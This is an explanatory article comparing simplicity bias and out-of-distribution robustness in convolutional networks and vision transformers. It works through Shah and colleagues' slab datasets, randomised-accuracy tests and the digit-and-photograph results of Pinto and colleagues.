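# Simplicity bias in vision transformers and convolutional networks, and which family generalises better under distribution shift

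## The two families of image classifier and how they are tested on changed data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numerical settings in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network's labels match the ones given for the training pictures, but it doesn't specify which property of a picture the network should use. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a network can label every cow correctly by detecting grass, and it may then fail on a cow on a beach. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones that also predict the label. It causes errors mainly under distribution shift, when the pictures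 a network has to classify come from a different source or style than its training pictures.

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks, the standard since 2012, or vision transformers, introduced in 2020. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about which family generalises better under distribution shift, and about whether the transformer's design explains any advantage it has.

### Convolutional networks

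A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter (a 3×3 window, say) by the filter's weights and adds the products into one number. These numbers form a new grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which become the next layer's input.

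This design builds in two assumptions about pictures. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the same weights apply everywhere, so a pattern that moves across the picture produces the same response at its new position. The area that affects each output grows only with depth. Two stacked 3×3 layers cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7, and the network also shrinks its feature maps, so later windows span more of the scene. Opposite corners of a photograph affect the same output only after many layers.

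*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a convolutional network built mostly from 3×3 filters. A plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%), and it also made more errors on the training images. To fix this, ResNet uses shortcut connections, which add the input x of a group of layers to the group's output: y = F(x) + x. The layers then have to learn only the difference F. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, has about 25 million weights and is the baseline convolutional network in most robustness studies.

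### Vision transformers

The transformer was originally a network for text. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to pictures with as few changes as they could. At the usual resolution of 224×224 pixels, their Vision Transformer (ViT) works like this:

1. The network cuts the picture into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16×16 pixels, which makes 196 patches.
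2. It writes out each patch as a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3 colours) and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. The result is the patch's embedding, a vector that stands for the patch from then on.
3. It adds a learned position vector to each embedding, because the later steps take no account of order. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch.
4. All 197 vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 12 in the base model. Each block applies self-attention and then a small two-layer network to every vector separately, with ResNet-style shortcuts around both.
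5. A final layer computes the label from the class token alone.

Self-attention is the step that moves information between patches. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the inner product of one patch's query with the keys of all patches, divides by √d, where d is the length of the query, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function). The patch's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. In matrix form:

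Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The base model runs twelve of these operations, called heads, side by side in every block. Even in the first block, a patch showing an ear can therefore use information from a patch showing a hoof, however far apart they are.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each attention head in trained vision transformers gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. Other heads in these layers attend to nearby patches and may do much the same job as early convolutional layers. Before training, the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout of the patches, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

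### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Transformers need a lot of training data because they have to learn so much from scratch. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT on ImageNet-1k without strong regularisation (techniques that keep a network from memorising its training set), its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of comparable size. They then trained models on subsets of JFT-300M, Google's internal set of about 300 million images. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

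Nearly all the comparisons use ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It is a subset of ImageNet-21k (called ImageNet-22k in some papers), which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021). The labels in ImageNet-21k are less consistent; for example, one photograph of a cow is labelled "cow" and another "animal". Some of its classes contain ten images or fewer.

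Researchers usually combine the two. They pre-train a network on the large collection, replace its last layer with one that has an output for each class of the target task, and train briefly on the target pictures. This second stage is called fine-tuning. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) measured how much the larger collection helps a convolutional network. Their BiT models are ResNets with a different normalisation method (the step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range) and up to four times the width. The largest has 928 million weights. It reached 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet-1k after pre-training on ImageNet-1k, and 85.4% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. The same change in pre-training raised its accuracy on a set of 102 flower species from 89.9% to 99.3%.

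Gains of that size can hide a difference between architectures, so a comparison is nearly useless if only one side had the larger pre-training. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) criticise an earlier study for comparing transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. In their own main comparison, all thirteen networks were trained first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k. Nine are convolutional (six BiT, three ConvNeXt) and four are transformers (two ViT, two Swin).

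### What each family took from the other

The distinction between the two families became less clear within two years of ViT's appearance. ViT's first step is equivalent to a convolution with a 16×16 filter that moves 16 pixels at a time.

DeiT keeps ViT's architecture and changes the training. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet-1k alone and made up for having less data with heavy augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training pictures. The base model reached 81.8% accuracy. They also tried distillation, in which the new network learns to imitate extra labels from a trained "teacher" network, and found that convolutional teachers worked better. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with 81.7% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron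 and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the convolutional network's built-in assumptions. The small version, DeiT-S, has 22 million weights and is usually compared with ResNet-50 in matched comparisons.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) changes the architecture so that it can use smaller patches of 4×4 pixels, which give 3,136 patches per picture. With that many patches, full self-attention would compare nearly ten million pairs in each of the first layers. Swin computes attention only inside windows of 7×7 patches, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 64. It shifts the windows by three patches in every second block so that information can cross their borders. Between stages it merges neighbouring patches, so its feature maps shrink in the same sequence as a ResNet's. Swin's attention therefore starts out local, which matters for any argument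 that attributes robustness to attention across the whole picture.

ConvNeXt, in turn, is a convolutional network that borrows from transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step towards Swin's design without adding self-attention. Accuracy on ImageNet-1k changed as follows.

| Change (cumulative) | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
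| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1 |
| Transformer training recipe: longer training, heavy augmentation, different optimiser | 78.8 |
| Layers redistributed between stages as in Swin | 79.4 |
| Picture cut into 4×4 patches at the input | 79.5 |
| Filters that each read a single map, in a wider network | 80.5 |
| Blocks that are wide in the middle and narrow at the ends | 80.6 |
| Blocks reordered, filters enlarged from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6 |
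| Smoother activation function (GELU), used once per block | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalisation layers, of the transformer's type | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the maps (the finished ConvNeXt-T) | 82.0 |
| For comparison: Swin-T | 81.3 |

The first step, changing the training recipe, closes 2.7 of the 5.2 points between the original ResNet-50 and Swin-T, so at least half of the transformer's apparent advantage did not come from its architecture. These accuracies were measured on ordinary ImageNet pictures and don't establish which of the changes also help on altered pictures. ConvNeXt also keeps up with Swin at larger scale, with the large versions reaching 87.5% and 87.3% respectively after ImageNet-21k pre-training.

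### Three things called robustness

The literature uses "robustness" for several abilities, and a result on one does not carry over to the others.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a network's accuracy on the same classes when the pictures come from a different source or style than the training data. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows might be tested on sketches of them. A network that has learned to identify cows by the grass around them can fail this test if the sketches have no grass.

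OOD detection instead tests whether a network signals uncertainty when a picture shows an object from a class outside its list. The standard test set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned with high confidence to one of its 1,000 classes, although they belong to none of them. Researchers mix these with ordinary ImageNet pictures, compute an uncertainty score for each, and check how well the score separates the two groups. Pinto and colleagues found the two families equally good at this. They also warn that the area under the precision-recall curve, a popular summary measure, can make a model look far superior merely because the two groups differ in size.

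Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to classify pictures correctly after an opponent has altered their pixels to force a wrong label, often too slightly for a person to notice. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. Both scored 0% against a strong attack limited to 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel. After they trained both networks on attacked pictures, DeiT-S scored 40.3% under a standard attack and ResNet-50 scored 32.3%. Giving ResNet-50 the transformer's activation function raised its score to 40.3% as well. The same paper does report a transformer advantage in OOD generalisation, so citations of it for "robustness" need to specify which kind.

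### The test sets

Six test datasets are common in studies of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. All of them use ImageNet classes, so researchers can test a network trained on ImageNet-1k without training it further.

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs, gathered by repeating the original collection procedure.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.
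- ImageNet-R contains renditions of the objects, such as paintings and cartoons, whose textures differ from those in photographs.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes, collected online.
- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) at five severities to the ordinary test pictures; studies usually report it as an error, so lower is better.
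- Stylized-ImageNet repaints pictures so that the overall shape survives and the local texture does not.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because ResNet-50 fails on them. The selection removed every candidate picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, along with any for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. A standard ResNet-50 therefore scores about zero by design. In the robustness tests of the ConvNeXt paper, Liu and colleagues list it at 0.0%, Swin-T at 21.6% and ConvNeXt-T at 24.2%. Most of the gap between ResNet-50 and any newer network may come from the selection. The set is still informative about other models, since *Natural Adversarial Examples* also reports that networks that played no part in the selection reliably misclassify the pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong.

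Early results on such sets favoured transformers, possibly because of how the two families process images. A convolutional network builds its answer from small neighbourhoods, which might push it towards texture and other local patterns. Self-attention connects distant parts of an object from the start, which might make its overall shape easier to learn. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe the credit given to self-attention as a common belief and set out to challenge it. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) still presents the robustness of heavily pre-trained ViTs to domain shift as established.

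Self-attention makes information from distant parts of an image available, but training determines whether the network uses it. If a patch of grass already predicts the label "cow", there is little pressure to learn the cow's shape. A global view therefore doesn't guarantee that transformers will avoid relying on simple, local cues, though many researchers expected that it would help them do so.

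## What simplicity bias is and how it is measured

It is hard to tell from ordinary photographs whether a network recognises a cow by the animal or by the grass around it, because nobody can say exactly where one feature ends and the next begins, or which is simpler. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by training networks on datasets they built so that every feature has a known complexity. Pinto, Torr and Dokania later used their test to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks.

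### Counting the pieces of a decision boundary

Suppose each input is a list of numbers, called coordinates, and a network has to sort inputs into two classes, positive and negative. Shah and colleagues treat each coordinate as one feature. They call one feature simpler than another if a classifier needs fewer linear pieces, at minimum, in its decision boundary (the border between the two classes) to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. They use three kinds of coordinate, which they call blocks.

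- In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. One cut at zero separates them perfectly.
- In a k-slab block, the examples lie in k separate bands that alternate between the classes. A 3-slab has negative examples in the middle band and positive examples in both outer bands, so a classifier needs two cuts. A k-slab needs k − 1 cuts, which makes four for a 5-slab and six for a 7-slab.
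- A noisy linear block is a linear block in which a fraction p of the examples lie between −0.1 and 0.1, where their position has nothing to do with their class. One cut is still the best a classifier can do, but it gets half of those examples wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − p/2. With p = 0.1, that is 95%.

The synthetic datasets combine these blocks, using 50 coordinates by default. In LMS-5, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. In MS-(5,7), one is a 5-slab and the other 49 are 7-slabs, so even the simplest feature is nonlinear. MS-5 has only 5-slabs. In all three, any single coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly. In a fourth dataset, one coordinate is linear but noisy and the other 49 are 7-slabs. Shah and colleagues also rotate the data at random so that no feature lines up with a single input of the network.

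### Randomised accuracy

A network that scores 100% on LMS-5 could be using any of the 50 features, or all of them. To find out which, Shah and colleagues replace one part of each input with the same part of another, randomly drawn input and leave the label alone. If S is the part they replace, x the original input, x′ the random one and y the label of x, then

randomised accuracy of S = probability that f(x′ on S, x elsewhere) = y

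The replaced part still looks like normal data, but it no longer carries information about the label. If the network depends entirely on S, its accuracy drops to chance, which is 50% for two classes of equal size. If it doesn't use S, its accuracy stays the same.

A small example shows why the test has to be run on both parts. Let x₁ be 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Let x₂ be 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. Then x₁ is a linear feature and x₂ is a 3-slab. A single cut on x₂ gets at most 75% right, because it always leaves half of the positive examples on the wrong side, but two cuts get everything right. Three different rules all have perfect ordinary accuracy:

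| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | x₁ randomised | x₂ randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive if x₁ is above 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Positive if x₂ is not 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Both features with equal weight, ties decided by a coin toss | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The 75% in the last row comes from how the rule handles ties. After one feature is randomised, the two features agree half of the time, and the rule is then right. They disagree the other half of the time, and the coin toss that breaks the tie is right in half of those cases. Only the pattern in the first row, 50% and 100%, fits a network that uses the simple feature alone.

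Accuracy can still miss a weak dependence. If a rule gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂, randomising x₂ moves the score for a positive example between 4 and 2 but never changes a predicted label, so the rule produces the same numbers as the first row. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the network's raw scores before and after randomisation. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) as well, which is 1 when every positive example scores higher than every negative one and about 0.5 when the scores are random.

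### What the trained networks used

On LMS-5 and MS-(5,7), Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks (in which every unit receives all outputs of the layer below), convolutional networks and recurrent networks. All of them used only the simplest feature. Randomising that feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5. Randomising all 49 other features together left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the scores the researchers plotted, which were for fully connected networks. The networks were able to learn the slabs. When the researchers removed the simplest feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples.

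A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple feature when the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Dropout, weight penalties and the scale of the initial weights made no difference. Changing the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) or the activation function didn't help either. Across three optimisers and four activation functions, the AUC after randomising the simplest feature stayed between 0.495 and 0.502. Ensembles and adversarial training also failed to make networks use the complex features. On MS-5, where all features are equally simple, networks with different random starting weights used different coordinates.

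Starting weights mattered when they weren't random. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then replaced one slab it did not use with a linear coordinate and trained it further. The network began to use the linear coordinate but still relied partly on slabs. When they mixed at least half random weights with the trained ones before the second round of training, the network came to rely only on the linear coordinate. This is relevant to real image classifiers because fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights rather than random ones.

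In these experiments, ignoring the complex features doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, because the simple feature alone predicts the label perfectly. In the noisy dataset, the linear coordinate allows only 95% accuracy, while each of the 49 slab coordinates allows 100%. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and picked the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each network. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to about 50% when they randomised the noisy coordinate. Accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the noisy coordinate allows. The networks had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous examples, although any one slab coordinate would have classified them correctly. When trained without the noisy coordinate, they learned the slabs and reached about 100% on test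 data.

I find this the most striking result in the paper, but it has a limited scope.

It concerns small fully connected networks on synthetic data. Shah and colleagues point out that a search over settings can't rule out that some form of gradient training would avoid the bias.

### What the theory proves

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their finding for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem concerns a dataset with d coordinates: the x₁ and x₂ of the example above, and d − 2 coordinates of pure noise. The network has k hidden units and computes

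f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at 1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the hidden weights wⱼ. After a few steps of gradient descent, each hidden unit has, with high probability, a weight of about 2/√k on the linear coordinate. Its weight on the slab coordinate has barely changed since initialisation and is smaller by a factor of roughly √d.

A rough calculation explains the difference. At the start, the noise coordinates largely determine which units are active, so a unit is active about equally often for every kind of example. Gradient descent then changes the unit's weight on a coordinate in proportion to the average of y times that coordinate, where y is 1 or −1. For x₁ this average is 1. For x₂ it is 0, because the positive examples at 1 and −1 cancel and the negative examples contribute nothing. The weights on x₁ grow until the active units, about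 half of the total, each contribute 1/√k × 2/√k = 2/k, for a score of about 1. At that score the loss in the theorem reaches zero, so the network has almost no error left from which to learn the slab.

Later theorems cover more kinds of data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, consider any dataset in which the coordinates are independent within each class, one coordinate separates the classes linearly, and at least one other separates them nonlinearly. They prove that an infinitely wide network comes to depend only on the linear coordinate, however many other coordinates there are. The proof assumes that training converges and that the linear coordinate leaves a wide enough gap between the classes.

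Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study the same architecture, which they call a two-layer network, on data that no single linear boundary can separate. If the starting weights are very small, the hidden units that grow gather around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. A network with thousands of units then behaves like one with a handful. For one pattern of four clusters, they show that the network keeps only these directions to the end of training, under an assumption that they checked by experiment but did not prove.

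The optimiser also matters in theory. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The data resemble the two-feature example, with blurred clusters in place of points. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary on the first feature. A simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent boundary that depends on both features, because even a small gradient towards the second feature produces a full-sized step. None of these theorems applies to deep convolutional networks or transformers.

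### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah and colleagues built the MNIST-CIFAR dataset to test real image classifiers. Each picture has a handwritten digit from MNIST in its top half and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 in its bottom half. One class pairs a zero with an automobile, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 pixels wide and 64 high.

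Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on these images of digits paired with photographs: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Randomising the photographs left their AUC at 1.00, while randomising the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.53. Two further versions with other digits and objects gave nearly the same results. The photographs alone would have been enough for good accuracy, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% at telling automobiles from trucks without any digits. Pinto, Torr and Dokania later found the same preference for digits in transformers.

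Simplicity is defined less exactly here than on the synthetic data. Shah and colleagues treat the digit as the counterpart of the linear block and the photograph as that of the slabs, without counting the linear pieces needed for a digit or a truck. That ordering is plausible, but the digit is also slightly more predictive, judging by GoogLeNet's 95.4% accuracy on the photographs.

A network can ignore the photographs when it answers and still encode some information about them. To test for this, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version, in which each digit always appears with the same class of photograph. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last-layer features, using pictures in which digits and photographs were no longer matched. This classifier identified the digit in about 99% of cases but the photograph in at most about 45%, compared with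 around 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. The first network had therefore kept some information about the photographs, but far less than it could have learned.

Experiments on these pictures also qualify Shah and colleagues' finding that the optimiser makes no difference. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on a version in which the photograph always matches the label but the digit matches it in only 95% of the training pictures. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of digit and photograph the network handles worst. It was 0.8% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 14.2% with Adam, rising to 71.0% and 84.7% after the last layer was refitted on balanced data. Adam therefore weakens the bias, but a network with 14.2% still follows the digit most of the time. The transformer training recipe that ConvNeXt adopted uses a variant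 of Adam, so a comparison of the two families can mix the effect of the optimiser with that of the architecture.

Other changes to training also help. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained models in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent. Models from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs than those from early rounds.

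Morwani and colleagues adapted the randomisation test to photographs that have no separate halves. They trained a small network on the features from a frozen, pre-trained ResNet-50, and looked for a few directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space that determine the small network's answers. On a two-class version of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, one direction was enough. Accuracy was 93.1% normally, 89.9% after they randomised everything except that direction, and 49.5% after they randomised only that direction. A second network could still classify the pictures well from the remaining directions. This is good evidence that the bias occurs outside artificial data, but a direction in feature space has no obvious visual meaning and could correspond to the object, the background or a mixture of both.

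### Simple features, spurious features and shortcuts

Simplicity bias is distinct from reliance on spurious features, though the two are often equated. Shah and colleagues link them only through the hypothesis that spurious features tend to be simple. A feature's simplicity depends on how easily a classifier can use it, but calling it spurious requires knowing whether it still predicts the label when the data change. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit is spurious only if someone decides that the photograph should determine the label.

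Sometimes the simple feature belongs to the object. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears, where colour alone works for nearly every animal except polar bears. A spurious feature can also be the more complex one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour was a simple spurious clue. Another experiment used a watermark at the edge of the picture as the spurious clue, drawn from a bank of random patterns that the network had to memorise one by one. The digit's shape was then the simpler feature, so simplicity bias protected the network from relying on the watermark.

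Marty and colleagues explain both cases by the cost of describing the labels in bits:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per label needed to correct the rule's predictions. A network should behave as if it picked the rule with the smallest total, L + ND. In an invented example, a colour rule has L = 200 and D = 0.5, a shape rule has L = 5,000 and D = 0.1, and a watermark rule has L = 45,000 and D = 0. The shape rule has a smaller total than the colour rule above 4,800 / 0.4 = 12,000 examples, and the watermark rule has a smaller total than the shape rule above 40,000 / 0.1 = 400,000. Between those sizes the network should use shape, the core feature. With more data it should switch to the watermark and become less robust. In the experiments, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features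 correlated closely with the predicted sizes (0.976). The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, but real networks often blend several.

Networks can also prefer a feature for reasons other than its simplicity in Shah and colleagues' sense. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The two features have the same form, but the network favoured the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the class less reliably. This may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

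A shortcut is not always the feature that a network learns first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares two artificial shortcut labels with the true label on *Waterbirds*, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. Early in training, the network learned one shortcut label faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

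Texture bias, the tendency to classify objects by surface pattern instead of shape, is narrower than simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues mention a hairless cat that a network could label an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. Wrinkled skin is a real feature of elephants, so it isn't spurious in the way a background is, and researchers can measure how much a network relies on it without assuming that it is simple.

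### Why the same bias helps on ordinary test data

Before 2020, researchers discussed simplicity bias mainly as an explanation of why neural networks work so well. Large networks can memorise a training set even when its labels are random, so fitting the training data does not guarantee accuracy on new data. In the linear block, a single cut at zero fits every training example, but so does a rule that is right at each training point and wrong everywhere in between. The first rule is right on all new examples and the second on almost none, so a preference for fewer cuts leads to the better rule.

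Some of this preference seems to exist before training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated how likely a network would be to compute each function if its weights were drawn at random from those that fit the training data. SGD found the more probable functions more often. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments in which a stronger preference for simple functions improved accuracy on image tasks.

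Training also favours simple patterns by learning them first. *Position* (2026) describes networks first picking up differences between the average inputs of the classes, then correlations between parts of the input, and only later more complex statistics. A network that learns simple patterns first can still learn complex ones later. Shah and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their networks never learned to use the complex features at all. These two effects are easy to confuse, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature contains several definitions of simplicity that are not equivalent.

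The benefits of simplicity bias mostly appear on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data, and its failures mostly appear under distribution shift. The noisy linear data are an exception, because the bias lowers accuracy by about five points even in-distribution. On Marty and colleagues' account, relying on the noisy coordinate could still give the shortest total description of the rule and the labels. That coordinate doesn't determine the labels of a tenth of the examples, and encoding those labels takes one bit each, or 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. A network should therefore switch to a slab only if the slab rule takes less than 4,000 extra bits to describe, but Marty and colleagues did not run their test on slabs. They also suggest that pre-training shortens the description of complex features, because the network has already learned part of what it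 needs to detect them. A pre-trained network might then start using the core feature with fewer examples of the new task.

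## The digit-and-photograph test on both families

Shah and colleagues ran their digit-and-photograph test only on convolutional networks. Pinto and colleagues repeated it on thirteen networks from both families, all pretrained on millions of photographs. Twelve of them, some with self-attention and some without, classified the pictures almost entirely by the digit rather than the vehicle below it.

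### The thirteen networks

Pinto and colleagues wanted to compare each family at its best, so they kept each architecture's standard training recipe for their nine convolutional networks and four transformers. They left out DeiT because Swin outperforms it, and ViTs with 32-pixel patches because the 16-pixel versions do better.

Bai and colleagues had made the opposite choice a year earlier. To bring the two families' training recipes closer together, they cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs (passes through the training set) to 100 and dropped some of its augmentation. Pinto and colleagues object that this weakened DeiT considerably, so the comparison is of limited use for picking the most robust model.

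They also choose not to pair models by number of weights. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have a little over 300 million weights, but ViT-L/16 splits an image into four times as many patches, needs about four times as much computation, and is more accurate.

Because each network kept its own training recipe, any difference between two networks could come from the recipe instead of the architecture. This matters less for the simplicity test than for the study's other comparisons. Nearly all the networks behaved the same way on the simplicity test, and the differences in recipe make that agreement, if anything, more convincing.

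### Results

Each picture pairs a zero with a photograph of an automobile or a one with a photograph of a truck, as in Shah and colleagues' version. Pinto and colleagues fine-tuned each network on these pictures for three epochs, then tested it with either the digits or the photographs randomised. They count a network as having simplicity bias if random digits reduce its accuracy to about 50% and random photographs leave it almost unchanged. All thirteen networks scored 100% on intact pictures.

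| Network | Family | Weights (millions) | Accuracy, digit randomised (%) | Accuracy, photograph randomised (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R50×1 | Convolutional | 25 | 48.39 | 100 |
| BiT-R50×3 | Convolutional | 217 | 48.14 | 100 |
| BiT-R101×1 | Convolutional | 44 | 48.50 | 99.94 |
| BiT-R101×3 | Convolutional | 387 | 48.19 | 99.89 |
| BiT-R152×2 | Convolutional | 232 | 48.39 | 99.94 |
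| BiT-R152×4 | Convolutional | 936 | 48.19 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88 | 48.29 | 99.94 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 196 | 48.20 | 99.89 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | 348 | 48.75 | 99.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 | 48.59 | 99.79 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 | 52.79 | 95.66 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 | 48.75 | 99.64 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 | 48.69 | 99.74 |

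Size made almost no difference among the convolutional networks. The largest BiT has 37 times as many weights as the smallest, but their scores are nearly identical.

A network that follows the digit is right whenever the random digit happens to match the label, so a score just below 50% doesn't mean it did worse than guessing. If all thirteen networks saw the same random digits, and about 48% of them matched the labels, every network that followed the digit would score about 48%. The published percentages differ by multiples of roughly 0.05 points, which suggests a test set of about 2,000 pictures. A 48% match would not be unusual in a set that size.

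ViT-L/16 is the exception, and its two scores fit together well. A random photograph contradicts the digit in about half of the pictures. ViT-L/16 misclassified 4.3% of all the pictures with random photographs, which is about 8.7% of the contradictory ones. Suppose that the photograph also overrides the digit in 8.7% of the contradictory pictures when the digit is random. Accuracy should then rise from the 48.2% typical of a pure digit-follower to

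48.2% + 0.087 × 51.8% ≈ 52.7%

The reported figure is 52.8%, so this network probably used the photograph a little. When the digit and photograph conflicted, its prediction still followed the digit more than nine times out of ten.

These scores are not enough to conclude that large transformers are less biased. Pinto and colleagues give one score per network, without error bars or a spread over repeated fine-tuning runs. The four-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 2,000 test pictures, but a second run of the same network might have produced a different score. Swin-L, the other large transformer, shows almost no use of the photograph.

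### Where ViT-B/16 directs its attention

For one of the transformers, ViT-B/16, Pinto and colleagues also plotted the attention weights over the picture, keeping the 30% of pixels with the highest values and blackening the rest. In their examples, the high values lie mainly on the digit. Their figure covers layers 1, 4 and 12 (the final block). Attention has no particular focus in the first layer and gathers around the digit in the later ones.

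This fits the idea that the early layers still process the whole picture and later layers attend to less of it. However, the maps cover only a few pictures and one network. A high attention weight also doesn't prove that a region affects the label, since later layers can discard what they receive. The randomised accuracies are much better evidence that ViT-B/16 ignores the photograph, and the maps mainly help show where in the network this happens.

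### The argument about self-attention

Pinto and colleagues use the experiment against the common belief that self-attention gives transformers more robust features. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Self-attention gives a transformer access to the whole picture, including the photograph.
2. The photograph alone predicts the label well enough for an accurate classifier.
3. Transformers fine-tuned on these pictures ignore the photograph anyway.
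4. Self-attention is therefore not sufficient to prevent simplicity bias.

The logic is sound, because one counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency, and ViT-B/16 is one. The Swin models are less clear-cut counterexamples because their attention starts out local. Pinto and colleagues sometimes write that self-attention "might not be sufficient", but if the second step holds, the "might" is unnecessary for this dataset.

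The second step has the least support in the study itself, because Pinto and colleagues report no control in which the networks train on the photographs alone. Other work partly fills the gap. Shah and colleagues reached 95.4% with GoogLeNet on automobiles against trucks. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, also reached 95.4% when they fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Both networks are convolutional. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k could very likely learn to tell cars from trucks too, but the control would have taken little compute.

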